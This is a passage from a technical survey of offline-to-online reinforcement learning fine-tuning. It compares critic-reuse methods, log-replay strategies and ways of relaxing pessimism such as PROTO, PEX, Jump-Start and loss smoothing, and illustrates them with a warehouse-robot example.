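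The locomotion gains are hard to credit to the critic alone. After CQL, the online penalty without a rebuilt critic already gave mostly stable improvement, though more slowly, and Luo and colleagues suggest that the penalty can be enough there. After TD3+BC, the alignment is necessary, but the re-evaluation can be skipped because TD3+BC already trains its critic with ordinary targets. The penalty also relies on test runs every 1,000 steps to identify the best policy, although using a recent policy instead gave similar results on most datasets.

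Alignment also updates the actor to find overrated actions, which can damage the policy before online training begins. The TD3 version's score fell from 92.0 to 78.6 on HalfCheetah "medium-expert" and from 59.3 to 50.0 on Hopper "medium-replay". The SAC version's scores mostly stayed about the same or rose.

### A second critic for online use

Shin and colleagues keep the offline critic and add a new one. Their method, OPT, puts a third phase between pretraining and fine-tuning. The frozen policy collects 25,000 live steps, and the algorithm makes 50,000 updates to the new critic on the log and the live data. If $\psi$ denotes the new critic's parameters and $\eta$ a step size, the loss is

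$$L_{\text{log}}(\psi) + L_{\text{live}}\big(\psi - \eta\nabla L_{\text{log}}(\psi)\big).$$

The second term measures how well the critic would fit the live data after one more training step on the log. It favours parameters for which training on one source doesn't worsen the fit to the other.

During fine-tuning both critics keep learning, and the actor maximises

$$(1-\kappa)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \kappa\,Q_{\text{new}}(s,a).$$

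On most datasets, $\kappa$ rises gradually from 0.1 or 0.3 to 0.9. If the old critic's value for a kick is 25 and the new one's is 4, the combined value used to train the actor is 22.9 at $\kappa = 0.1$ and 6.1 at $\kappa = 0.9$.

With ten seeds and 300,000 online steps, OPT raised TD3's total over nine locomotion datasets from 752.4 to 939.1. Both versions made five updates per step, so the update rate doesn't explain the difference. The other methods in the comparison ran with their own settings, so OPT's lead over them is harder to interpret. Shin and colleagues then varied the second critic, with five seeds:

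| Second critic | Nine locomotion datasets | Six AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 933.9 | 562.6 |
| Trained first on live data only | 882.0 | 439.2 |
| Random initialisation, used at once | 843.1 | 415.0 |
| Trained first on both, with a plain sum of losses | not tested | 405.0 |
| None (the old critic gets the extra training) | 820.6 | not tested |

The total of 843.1 for random initialisation appears to be an addition error, since the nine published scores sum to 860.1. If so, OPT's advantage over random initialisation is 74 points rather than 91, or about eight points per dataset.

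Most of the benefit of having a second critic comes from one dataset. OPT's total score is 113 points higher than that of the version without a second critic, and 79 of those points come from the random Walker2d dataset, where OPT scored 88.1 and the other version scored 9.3. The average gain on the other eight datasets is about four points. On AntMaze, the differences between the ways of preparing the critic come almost entirely from the large mazes.

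The locomotion total rose with more warm-up data, from 861.3 with 6,250 steps to 933.9 with 25,000, but only slightly further, to 940.8, with 100,000. The longer collection periods also came with more updates to the new critic, so the extra data may not account for all of the improvement.

OPT added less to RLPD, a stronger algorithm that already uses an ensemble of critics and a high update rate. Shin and colleagues added an offline phase to RLPD, and then OPT. The locomotion average was 96 for RLPD from scratch, 99 with the offline phase and 102 with OPT. On AntMaze all three were between 96 and 98. More critics and more frequent updates may therefore correct much of what OPT corrects in plain TD3.

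### Pretraining the policy alone

Li, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) went further in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* and dropped the offline critic. Their method, CFP, pretrains the policy for a million steps purely by imitating logged actions. It then creates a critic with random weights and trains it on the log, usually for 10,000 updates, before going online. They call this stage a warm-up, but it involves no live steps. The log stays in the replay buffer throughout.

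They compared CFP with conventional pretraining in four algorithms, using five seeds and 25 robot-arm tasks from the OGBench benchmark. Averaging their success rates over the 25 tasks gives:

| Algorithm | Start, conventional | Start, CFP | End, conventional | End, CFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QC | 37% | 34% | 75% | 81% |
| FQL | 20% | 4% | 52% | 62% |
| QCFQL | 27% | 4% | 76% | 83% |
| QCFQL-nstep | 23% | 7% | 80% | 82% |

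QC is the cleanest test of the critic's effect. Its policy, trained by imitation, proposes 32 or 64 action sequences, and the critic picks the best. Both versions train the policy this way, so the comparison mostly isolates the critic. In the other three algorithms, conventional pretraining also uses the critic to improve the policy, so CFP changes both the critic and the policy. Half of QC's improvement comes from a single puzzle, on which success was 1% with the old critic and 85% with a fresh one.

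CFP's low starting scores matter when training on real equipment. On the five "scene" tasks, QCFQL began at 84% success with conventional pretraining and 8% with CFP. Both finished at 100%, but a warehouse robot that started at 8% would fail most of its early attempts.

The end scores are probably the best from each run. None is below its starting score, and 12 of the 40 puzzle entries exactly equal their starting scores. FQL's conventional puzzle scores also average 54%, although Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the final rate as below 40%. Best scores would hide forgetting, so this table is weak evidence about stability.

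CFP made little consistent difference on three tasks from Robomimic, a benchmark with logs from human operators. Those logs contain only successful runs, so the result fits the explanation that a fresh critic helps most when the old one has learned overly low values from a log full of failures.

An ablation by Li, Zhang and colleagues also supports this. When they stopped the fresh critic from influencing the actor during the critic's warm-up, longer warm-ups lowered the critic's values and hurt later fine-tuning. They also built a 16-state example in which the fresh critic ended closer to the true values. But they designed the example so that the logged behavior heads for a bad ending almost every time, so it only illustrates the mechanism.

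### Costs and warning signs

| Repair | Live steps before online updates | Training cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | None | Almost nothing beyond CQL | Values at logged states lie well below the returns in the log |
| WSRL | 5,000 | Four critic updates per live step | Values on the warm-up data sink once updates begin |
| Luo and colleagues | None | About 3 hours, after 5.4 hours of CQL | The policy's test score falls during alignment |
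| OPT | 25,000 | 6,000 seconds in total, against 4,000 for TD3 | The new critic predicts warm-up returns no better than the old one |
| CFP | None | About 30 seconds for 10,000 updates | The policy starts far below a conventionally pretrained one |

OPT's 25,000 steps would take the warehouse robot just over eight minutes. CFP's warm-up can be longer on hard tasks, and Li, Zhang and colleagues used 200,000 updates for the four-cube task. The times come from different graphics cards.

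### Is the offline critic worth saving?

CFP's results suggest discarding the critic and keeping only the policy, but Zhou and colleagues found that the critic's usefulness depends on the task. Starting WSRL with the pretrained critic instead of a randomly initialized one sped up learning on AntMaze but did not help in some other domains. The pretrained policy was crucial on Kitchen. They suggest that AntMaze's logs cover the maze widely enough to produce a good critic.

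On the two large mazes, OPT did better when the actor shifted gradually from the old critic to the new one than when it followed either alone. The gradual shift scored 78.2 and 90.6, compared with 46.0 and 52.0 for the old critic alone and 41.8 and 49.0 for the new one alone. On the random locomotion logs, by contrast, Shin and colleagues judged the old critic too biased to use and set its weight to zero from the start.

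Much of the disagreement may come from whether a method keeps the log. WSRL discards it, so the old critic holds information about values that the new data can't replace quickly. CFP keeps replaying the log, which lets a fresh critic relearn whatever was useful in the old one. None of these studies varies both whether to keep the log and whether to keep the old critic while using the same pretrained policy, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

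Researchers agree more that a critic should have some training before it guides the actor. On the large "play" maze, OPT scored 1.0 when the second critic started with random weights, compared with 46.0 using the old critic alone. CFP could also become unstable without its warm-up.

If a team still has its log, the safest course is probably to save the old critic, train a replacement, and compare how well each predicts the returns from a short live warm-up with the policy frozen. These returns test only the values of actions the policy takes, so the critic that predicts them better could still overrate other actions. The team should therefore also check whether either critic gives higher values to actions the policy avoids.

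## Deciding whether to keep replaying the logged data

The choice between an old critic and a fresh one depends partly on whether the algorithm keeps training on the logged data. A team can put logged and live transitions in one buffer, draw a fixed share of every batch from each source, favour logged transitions that resemble live ones, or stop using the logged data. These options differ mainly in how quickly live data dominate training.

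### One buffer, two buffers or no log

With one merged buffer, the algorithm samples uniformly from all logged and live transitions. If there are $M$ logged and $n$ live transitions, live ones make up $n/(M+n)$ of a batch on average. For a typical D4RL log of a million steps, that is 5% after 50,000 live steps and 20% after 250,000. The warehouse robot's year of records has about 1.6 billion steps, so a day of live steps would make up 0.3% of the buffer.

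Lee and colleagues compared a merged buffer with live data alone on HalfCheetah "medium", starting from a CQL agent and fine-tuning with SAC. With live data alone, the average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000. With the merged buffer, the return was stable at first but then improved slowly because few updates used the new data.

RLPD makes up every batch from half logged and half live data. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, designed it to work without pretraining, so a robot using it would fall over at first, even if its logged data were good.

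Besides its ensemble and frequent updates, RLPD relies on layer normalisation, which limits how far a critic can extrapolate. If the critic's last layer has weights $w$ and its normalised inputs $\psi$ have a length of at most 1, then

$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^\top \operatorname{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \lVert w\rVert$$

for every action, including actions that never occur in the data. (Standard layer normalisation gives $n$ inputs a length of about $\sqrt n$, so the real limit is looser by that factor.) This matters most with narrow logs. When Ball and colleagues reduced Adroit's data to 22 human demonstrations, RLPD made no progress on any task without layer normalisation.

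They also compared batches split evenly between logged and new data with batches drawn from a single merged buffer. With the 22 demonstrations, the even split helped the agent find rewards on the pen task and reduced the variation between seeds on the door task. With a large log of mediocre locomotion, the merged buffer helped early in training but held back final performance. The exact share of logged data mattered less. Using 25% logged data gave a slightly better final result on Walker2d "medium", but learning was slower and less consistent on tasks with rare rewards.

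### Favouring logged data that resemble live data

A fixed share treats all logged transitions alike, although some may be much more relevant to the current policy than others. Lee and colleagues' balanced replay ranks transitions by the density ratio

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\text{on}}(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s,a)},$$

where $d^{\text{on}}$ and $d^{\text{off}}$ are the distributions of live and logged state-action pairs. Estimating either distribution is hard, so a small network learns the ratio directly by maximising

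$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{live}}\Big[\log\frac{2w}{1+w}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[\log\frac{2}{1+w}\Big].$$

Apart from a constant, this is the usual objective for a classifier trained on equal numbers of live and logged pairs to estimate the probability $p = w/(1+w)$ that a pair is live. A pair with $p = 0.8$ has a ratio of $w = 4$.

The chance of drawing a transition is proportional to its priority,

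$$\tilde w(s,a) = \frac{w(s,a)^{1/T}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[w^{1/T}\big]}.$$

The temperature $T$ brings extreme ratios closer to 1. With $T = 5$, the value for the locomotion tasks, ratios of 1,024 and 1/1,024 become 4 and 1/4 before normalisation. The algorithm then draws a transition with the first ratio 16 times as often as one with the second, instead of about a million times.

New live transitions need a high starting priority, or the log would swamp them. Logged transitions start at 1 and live ones at

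$$P_0 = \frac{M}{1000}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

For a million logged transitions and $\rho = 0.5$, $P_0$ is 1,000, so the first 1,000 live transitions together have the same priority as the entire log. After the algorithm uses a transition, it replaces that transition's starting value with $\tilde w$.

ARB, the method in *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, needs no extra network. It asks how likely the current policy would be to take the recorded actions. Each transition gets the weight of the whole run $\tau$ it belongs to, which, apart from a constant factor and limits on extreme values, is

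$$\omega(\tau) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda\,|\tau|}\sum_{t}\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big).$$

Averaging over a run prevents a few unusual steps from dominating the batches. The limits on the log-likelihood also affect performance. On a large AntMaze task, raising the upper limit from 7 to 12 cut the score from 82.0 to 29.5.

ARB's weights don't account for how often the policy would reach a state, so a logged run through postures the robot no longer visits can keep a high weight if the policy would still choose similar actions there. ARB also recomputes all the weights every 1,000 live steps. For the warehouse robot, this would mean evaluating 1.6 billion transitions every 20 seconds, so the team would have to use a sample of its log.

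The following example shows the share of live data in an average batch when the log holds a million transitions. It leaves out the extra starting priority in balanced replay. In the first balanced-replay row, the network assigns a ratio of 1,024 to live pairs and 1/1,024 to logged ones. In the second, half the log looks exactly like the live data, so that half and the live pairs both have a ratio of 2, while the rest of the log stays at 1/1,024. For ARB, the average log-likelihood is 2 lower on logged runs than on live ones.

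| Option | After 50,000 live steps | After 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged buffer | 5% | 20% |
| Half and half | 50% | 50% |
| Balanced replay, log unlike live data | 44% | 80% |
| Balanced replay, half the log like live data | 8% | 29% |
| ARB, $\lambda = 5$ | 7% | 27% |
| ARB, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 73% | 93% |
| No log | 100% | 100% |

Lee and colleagues observed the same contrast in real runs. Balanced replay soon stopped drawing logged data when the log was random, but kept drawing it throughout when the log was "medium-expert". The two ARB rows show that the results depend heavily on $\lambda$. The ARB experiments set it to 5 for Cal-QL and 0.5 for the other two algorithms.

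Those experiments ran for a million live steps with four seeds. The scores below are averages over Cal-QL, PEX and FamO2O, a method that trains a family of policies with different degrees of caution.

| Log | Merged buffer | Half and half | Balanced replay | ARB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random | 18.8 | 22.6 | 20.7 | 32.0 |
| Locomotion, medium-replay | 75.4 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 86.6 |
| Locomotion, medium | 70.3 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 86.7 |
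| Locomotion, medium-expert | 97.5 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 100.3 |
| AntMaze | 78.6 | 84.8 | 81.7 | 88.2 |

ARB's advantage is large on poor logs and small on good ones, which is consistent with it helping mainly by phasing out bad data. Balanced replay did about as well as half-and-half batches, but this test left out the ensemble that Lee and colleagues designed it to work with.

### No share is best everywhere

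In *ROAD*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned IQL agents on 24 D4RL tasks, with logged data making up 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of each batch. Each of the six shares was the best on at least one task. The 10% share had the highest average score, 62.2, and was the best on eight tasks. The 50% share averaged 56.3, and training without logged data averaged 54.1.

The low average without the log comes largely from the three Kitchen tasks, where scores were between 0.4 and 10, compared with 38 to 52 when a tenth of each batch came from the log. On the other 21 tasks, more replay often lowered scores, and batches drawn half from the log averaged 58.2, compared with 61.1 without it.

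ROAD adjusts the share of logged data during training, choosing between 10 and 50%. It selects the share with a multi-armed bandit, a procedure that tries several options and increasingly picks those with the best recent results. To score a share, it uses the critic to compare the policy's actions with the recorded ones. The score goes up if the policy's actions have higher estimated values on logged states, where the critic should be reliable, and goes down if they do on live states, where a high estimate may be an error.

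ROAD averaged 72.0. Picking the best fixed share for each task in hindsight would have given 66.4, so adjusting the share over time seems to help. But the results come from only four seeds, and on some tasks the scores for a single share had standard deviations above 20 points. The score also comes from the critic, so it could be unreliable when the log is too narrow to train the critic well.

### When discarding the log works

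A log can be too large to keep training on, or the team that fine-tunes a policy may never receive it. Zhou and colleagues argue that replay can also slow learning once the risky early stage of fine-tuning is over. In their tests, Cal-QL learned more slowly while replaying its log than RLPD did from scratch. But RLPD also replays the log, so this result is stronger evidence against continued pessimistic updates than against replaying the data.

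WSRL, the warm-up method that doesn't replay the log, was also tested on a robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and seven minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. SERL, a robotics system built on RLPD, had the same log of about 17,000 transitions and succeeded in none after 50 minutes. SERL had no pretrained policy, so the comparison shows the value of pretraining but doesn't isolate the effect of discarding the log.

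Removing the log can also change the effect of behaviour cloning, a loss term that trains some policies to imitate the actions in their training data. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that without the log, this term makes the policy imitate its own recent and limited experience. The range of actions shrinks, and the critic then gets less varied data. Freezing the pretrained imitation model, rather than continuing to train it, substantially improved fine-tuning for three algorithms on seven groups of OGBench tasks. A team that discards its log should therefore check every loss term designed for use with logged data.

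### Comparing the pretrained policy with its log

Li and colleagues propose that fine-tuning should preserve whichever performs better, the pretrained policy or the log. The policy's performance is its average return $J(\pi_0)$, and the log's is the average return of its recorded runs, $J(\pi_{\mathcal D})$.

They tested this on 21 combinations of task and dataset from locomotion, AntMaze, Adroit and Kitchen. Each had three pretrained policies, from Cal-QL, from plain behaviour cloning and from ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC. This made 63 settings, which they ran with ten seeds, 500,000 live steps and one update per step. They used statistical tests with a margin of 5 points on the D4RL scale to classify the policy as stronger than the log, weaker, or about equal. (They call these the Superior, Inferior and Comparable regimes.)

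Two of the fine-tuning methods preserve the policy without using the log. One begins with a 5,000-step warm-up, and the other keeps applying the offline algorithm's restrictions to the new data. The other two methods preserve the data by drawing half of each batch from the log. One keeps the pretrained weights, and the other resets them all to random values. Li and colleagues took the better method from each pair and compared their returns near the end of training.

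| Winner after fine-tuning | Policy stronger (32 settings) | About equal (8) | Log stronger (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving the policy | **24** | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | **2** | 3 |
| Preserving the data | 2 | 4 | **19** |

The bold entries mark the correct predictions, 45 of 63. In three settings, the opposite of the predicted approach worked better. Always preserving the policy would have been right 27 times and always preserving the data 25 times, so comparing the two returns is much more accurate than either fixed choice.

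The rule predicted only two of the eight near-ties correctly, although the approaches differed by less than 10 points in six of the eight. With no margin, the rule was right 46 times and the result was the opposite of its prediction five times. With a 10-point margin, those counts fell to 37 and two.

The quality of the logged data doesn't by itself determine whether to preserve the data or the pretrained policy. In the Kitchen "partial" task, the logged runs average 58.6. The rule favours preserving the policy with Cal-QL, whose pretrained policy scores 76.4, but preserving the data with ReBRAC, whose policy scores 13.3 after pretraining on the same runs.

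The evidence is less broad than 63 settings might suggest, because 17 of the 23 settings where the log was stronger come from Adroit and Kitchen. The logs there contain many successful runs, but pretraining often failed. The rule also fits WSRL's failure on Adroit's ball-moving task, where every logged run succeeds.

Picking the better method from each pair relies on results that a team with one robot won't have when it chooses. Where the policy was stronger, this hardly matters, because warm-up beat continued restrictions in 27 of 32 settings. Where the log was stronger, resetting the weights beat keeping them in only 13 of 23, so a team that followed the rule would still have a difficult choice between the two.

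### The cost of choosing wrongly

One of the two possible mistakes hurts performance much more than the other. The next table gives the average difference, in D4RL points, between the best return during 500,000 steps of fine-tuning and the better of the two starting points.

| Method | Policy stronger | About equal | Log stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, no log | +47 | +50 | −18 |
| Half and half, pretrained weights | +42 | +64 | +2 |
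| Half and half, reset weights | +40 | +52 | +10 |

Continuing to replay the logged data when the policy is stronger than the data lowers performance by about 5 points on average, while discarding the data when it is stronger than the policy lowers performance by 20 to 28 points. These averages combine very different tasks, but they suggest keeping the data when it is unclear which is stronger.

The length of fine-tuning also matters. Where the policy was stronger than the log, agents with reset weights were still 3 points below the starting level after 50,000 steps, or 17 minutes for the warehouse robot, while agents with a warm-up were 17 points above it. Where the log was stronger, replaying it and keeping the offline algorithm's restrictions gave the best early results, but this combination later fell behind. Resetting makes sense only when the policy is weak, the run is long and the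 robot can safely start again from scratch.

### What happens to the critic

To explain these results, Li and colleagues compared warm-up with half-and-half replay after Cal-QL pretraining, tracking the critic's TD loss separately on logged and live data. In the earlier case where values diverged, the logged data was stronger than the policy, and the algorithm no longer used that data. In the milder case, the policy was stronger. Replaying the log kept the critic stable in both cases.

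In both cases, the loss on live data was lower with warm-up than with replay. A critic that no longer has to fit the log can fit new experience more closely, which helps if there is little left to learn from the log but hurts if the log contains the best behaviour available.

These measurements don't establish that critic error determines which method performs better. Even in the milder case, the loss on logged data rose considerably while the agent did well. The size of the loss also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a team can't use these runs to set thresholds for its own robot.

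### Other ways to compare them

Average return can be a crude measure when rewards are rare. A policy that always carries a parcel almost to the right shelf scores the same as one that never moves. Li and colleagues therefore tried rewards for partial progress, such as the distance to the goal in AntMaze. These rewards gave correct predictions in 16 of the 27 settings with rare rewards, while plain returns gave correct predictions in 21. Distance ignores walls, so an ant stuck behind one can appear close to success.

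Another criterion, which needs no live test, compares the pretrained critic's average estimate on the logged data with the returns that followed. It was right in 32 of the 63 settings and gave the opposite answer in 19, which makes it a poor substitute for running the policy. If the critic overestimates returns, a useless policy can look better than the logged data.

They also replaced the log's average return with the return of a policy cloned from it. With this change, the test predicted correctly in 26 settings. It did poorly partly because a third of the policies were themselves clones, so in those settings the test compared a policy with itself and always predicted a tie.

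None of these criteria measures coverage. Suppose one log contains 1,000 runs that each score 5, and another contains 950 that score 0 and 50 that score 100. Both average 5. If the pretrained policy scores 30, the rule favours preserving the policy in both cases, but the second log contains 50 runs that score well above the policy, and the agent might still learn from them. Li and colleagues accept that coverage may matter and leave it to later work. Balanced replay or ARB could be a sensible compromise for such a log, but their study didn't test either.

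### A procedure for the warehouse robot

Suppose that the old controller delivered 62% of its parcels over 10,000 logged attempts. The team can decide as follows.

1. Divide the log into attempts that start and end like the live ones, and compute their average return.
2. Run the frozen policy and measure its return in the same way.
3. If the policy is better by clearly more than 5 points, warm up and fine-tune on live data.
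4. If the log is better by clearly more than 5 points, draw half of each batch from it.
5. If the result is unclear, keep some logged data in every batch, and look for excellent runs that the average hides.

If the new policy delivers 81 parcels in 100 attempts, its advantage is 19 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 27, and the team can fine-tune without the log. If it delivers 66, the interval is about −5 to 13, and the team should keep replaying the log. If it delivers 40, the log is clearly stronger and replay is the better choice, though the team might first try a different pretraining method, as the Kitchen example suggests.

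The second step takes the most time. If each delivery takes 100 seconds, 100 attempts take nearly three hours, whereas a 5,000-step warm-up takes only as long as one delivery. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points in the worst case would take about 400 attempts, or 11 hours. A simulator can reduce the time needed on the robot if it matches the robot well. A team that can't spare the time for the test, or for which every failed delivery is serious, has a reason to keep replaying the log by default.

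A team that stops replaying the logged data should still store it. If deliveries fail and the critic's values on the logged data diverge, the team can restore the pretrained policy and restart training with batches that are half logged data and half new data.

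## Relaxing pessimism without losing the pretrained policy

Restoring a saved policy only helps after deliveries have failed. Constraining the new policy to stay close to the old one can prevent some of those failures, but it also slows improvement. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) pretrained agents on logs of random movement, then fine-tuned them for 500,000 live steps. Cal-QL, which keeps its conservative penalty online, averaged 12.0 over three locomotion tasks, while TD3+BC agents that dropped their imitation term when live training began averaged 57.6.

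A small calculation shows where the trade-off comes from. Suppose the actor maximises the critic's value minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from the pretrained policy $\pi_0$. The best policy is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

Suppose the pretrained robot chooses a kick 1% of the time and its usual stride 99% of the time, and the critic assigns the kick a value 2 higher. With $\alpha = 2$, the odds of a kick rise by a factor of $e$, so the robot kicks 2.7% of the time, however long it trains. The penalty prevents a collapse if the critic is wrong, but it also keeps the robot from using the kick if the kick is better. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the constraint has to loosen at some point. The methods below differ in what makes it loosen.

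### A penalty that follows the policy

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *PROTO*, measure the divergence from the previous policy $\pi_k$ instead of the pretrained one:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[Q^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \alpha \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)}\Big].$$

The TD target includes the same kind of penalty for the next action:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big[Q(s',a') - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_k(a' \mid s')}{\pi_{k-1}(a' \mid s')}\Big], \qquad a' \sim \pi_k(\cdot \mid s').$$

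In the example, every update now multiplies the odds of a kick by $e$. The robot kicks 2.7% of the time after one update, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. The penalty limits how much the policy changes in each update, but not how much it can change over many updates.

Five updates leave almost no time for live data to correct the critic. PROTO therefore compares the policy with a delayed copy of itself, whose weights move a fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current ones at each update. On locomotion, where $\tau = 0.005$, the copy closes half the gap in about 140 updates. On AntMaze and Adroit, where $\tau = 0.00005$, this takes about 14,000 updates, or nearly five minutes for the warehouse robot at one update per action. The weight $\alpha$ also falls linearly, starting at 2 on locomotion and Adroit and 0.5 on AntMaze, and reaching zero after 1.1 million live steps.

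Li, Hu and colleagues support the design with a bound. If $\epsilon_j$ is the critic's error at iteration $j$, then after $k$ iterations

$$\lVert Q^* - Q^k\rVert_\infty \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big\lVert \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=0}^{k}\epsilon_j\Big\rVert_\infty + \frac{4}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{v_{\max}}{k+1},$$

where $v_{\max}$ is a limit on the values. Without the penalty, the error term is $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_j \gamma^{k-j}\lVert\epsilon_j\rVert_\infty$. Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 1 left over from pretraining. After 100 iterations, it can add at most 2 to the gap with the penalty and 72 without it. After about 640 iterations the order reverses, because $0.99^k$ eventually shrinks faster than $1/k$. So the bound favours a penalty that is strong early and then goes away, which is roughly what the falling $\alpha$ provides.

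Little more than that follows from the bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 100, yet the second term stays above 100 until nearly iteration 400. The averaged errors also cancel only if they differ in sign, and overestimates from pretraining tend to persist.

The results, mostly learning curves, cover 16 D4RL tasks with five seeds. PROTO ended with higher scores than IQL, AWAC and PEX on most tasks. The most informative comparison replaces the moving reference with the pretrained policy and keeps the falling $\alpha$. That version did about as well as IQL or better, but worse than PROTO. On AntMaze the success rates were similar, but PROTO's agents reached the goal in far fewer steps.

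PROTO also worked after plain behaviour cloning, with a critic then fitted to the cloned policy, and its final performance was close to what it reached after offline RL. The extra term adds little computation, since a million online steps with an update each took about 20 minutes on one graphics card. But the term doesn't guarantee a safe start, since PROTO's returns still fell in tests by Wang and colleagues.

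### A frozen copy beside a learning one

PEX leaves the pretrained policy untouched. Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, freeze it and add a second policy that learns. In each state both policies propose an action, and the algorithm picks proposal $a_i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a_i)/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(Q(s,a_j)/\alpha)}.$$

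The critic carries over from pretraining, and training batches mix logged and live data. The robot uses the actions proposed by the learning policy more often as their value rises, without a fixed schedule, and it can keep using the pretrained policy in states where that policy is still better.

The weakness is that the critic chooses between the two policies' actions, so its errors can keep the robot from using the old skill, even though the frozen policy retains it. If the critic values the frozen policy's stride at 60 and the new policy's kick at 61, the robot kicks 73% of the time at $\alpha = 1$. If the critic overrates the kick at 75, the robot almost always kicks.

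The HiP3 experiments include PEX and plain IQL, PEX's usual pretraining method, on 12 locomotion datasets with 100,000 live steps. Averaging their scores by type of log gives:

| Log | PEX | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.6 | 14.4 |
| Medium-replay | 40.8 | 32.2 |
| Medium | 71.8 | 54.6 |
| Medium-expert | 75.4 | 98.1 |

PEX learned more than IQL from poor logs but did worse on the best ones, where the frozen policy is most worth protecting. The two methods ran from different codebases, so pretraining may account for some of the difference. Still, the last row is consistent with the concern about the critic. Saving the old policy lets a team revert to it, but a team can't rely on it to prevent the drop.

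### Handing over the end of each episode

In Jump-Start, the basis of the JSRL baseline in WSRL's tests, the pretrained policy (the guide) acts for the first $h$ steps of each episode and the learning policy acts for the rest. At first, $h$ is one less than the episode's length, so the learning policy controls only the last step. The algorithm lowers $h$ when recent returns (averaged over five episodes in Wang and colleagues' runs) exceed $1-\epsilon$ times the best earlier result.

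The reason for starting at the end is that a strange action early in an episode can put the robot somewhere the guide handles badly for all the remaining steps, while a strange last step usually does little harm. This reasoning fits running tasks, where every step earns a reward, but it fits parcel delivery less well, because the final steps place the parcel on the shelf and an error there loses the whole reward.

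The tolerance $\epsilon$ is hard to set. Wang and colleagues got the best results with a small $\epsilon$ when they started from near-optimal policies, but needed a larger one when they started from mediocre policies. Success-or-failure rewards make the rule even cruder. A robot that delivers 81% of its parcels has a 35% chance of five successes in a row. After one such streak, even with a 10% tolerance, the robot must again succeed five times out of five before $h$ can fall.

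Handover schedules that ignore the returns don't help either. Wang and colleagues tried handing over control along linear, sigmoid and reversed exponential curves, each at four speeds, and performance fell severely with every one.

Their own version, Automatic Jump-Start (AJS), replaces the noisy average with a learned estimate:

1. Pretrain with InAC, and use fitted Q evaluation (training a separate value function for a given policy) to estimate the pretrained policy's return from the start states in the log.
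2. Let the guide act for $h$ steps and the learner for the rest. Keep updating the guide with InAC and the learner with SAC.
3. After each episode, estimate the return of this mixture with the value function, which also keeps training.
4. If the estimate is at least as high as the one from step 1, lower $h$ by $2T/j$, where $T$ is the episode length and $j$ the planned number of episodes.

With 500 episodes of 1,000 steps each, $h$ falls by at most four steps per episode, so a full handover takes at least 250 episodes. The guide also learns, which matters because InAC alone rarely damages a policy.

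Over nine combinations of locomotion task and logged dataset, with 15 seeds each, AJS improved about as much as SAC, and its performance dropped far less during training. Performance dropped slightly more than with InAC alone but ended higher. On HalfCheetah, how much control AJS gave the learner also depended on the starting policy. The learner soon took over much of the episode when that policy was mediocre, but settled at controlling fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps when it was near-optimal.

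AJS has no tolerance to tune, but it depends on the estimate from step 1, which stays fixed. If the pretrained policy is worth 60 and the estimate is 70, the learner gains no more control until the mixture appears to be worth more than 70. If the estimate is 50, the learner can gain control even when the mixture is worth only 55. The published procedure has no step that raises $h$ again. A team could add one, and could check the estimate against measured deliveries during warm-up.

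### From the offline loss to the online one

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues leave the policy in full control and change the loss gradually. Their method, loss smoothing, trains both the actor and the critic on a weighted average of their offline and online losses. The online loss has weight $\alpha_t = t/h$ after $t$ live steps, rising from 0 to 1 over $h$ steps, and the offline loss has weight $1-\alpha_t$. The offline losses use batches from the log, and the online losses use live batches.

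When TD3 follows TD3+BC, the two actor losses can differ by orders of magnitude, so a small share of the online loss could outweigh the offline one. The method therefore multiplies the online actor loss by $c_0^{\,1-\alpha_t}$, where $c_0$ is the critic's weight in the offline loss. The multiplier rises to 1 by the end of the ramp.

In the earlier TD3+BC example, where the critic's value is $2a$ and $c_0$ is 0.1, an abrupt switch to TD3 sends the action from 0.1 to 1. With a ramp of 50,000 steps, the actor maximises

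$$(1-\alpha_t)(0.2a - a^2) + \alpha_t\, 0.1^{\,1-\alpha_t}\, 2a.$$

| Live steps | Time on the robot | Share of offline loss | Weight of imitation relative to the critic | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 min | 100% | 10 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 1 min 40 s | 90% | 8.8 | 0.11 |
| 12,500 | 4 min 10 s | 75% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| 25,000 | 8 min 20 s | 50% | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| 37,500 | 12 min 30 s | 25% | 0.56 | 1.00 |
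| 50,000 | 16 min 40 s | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

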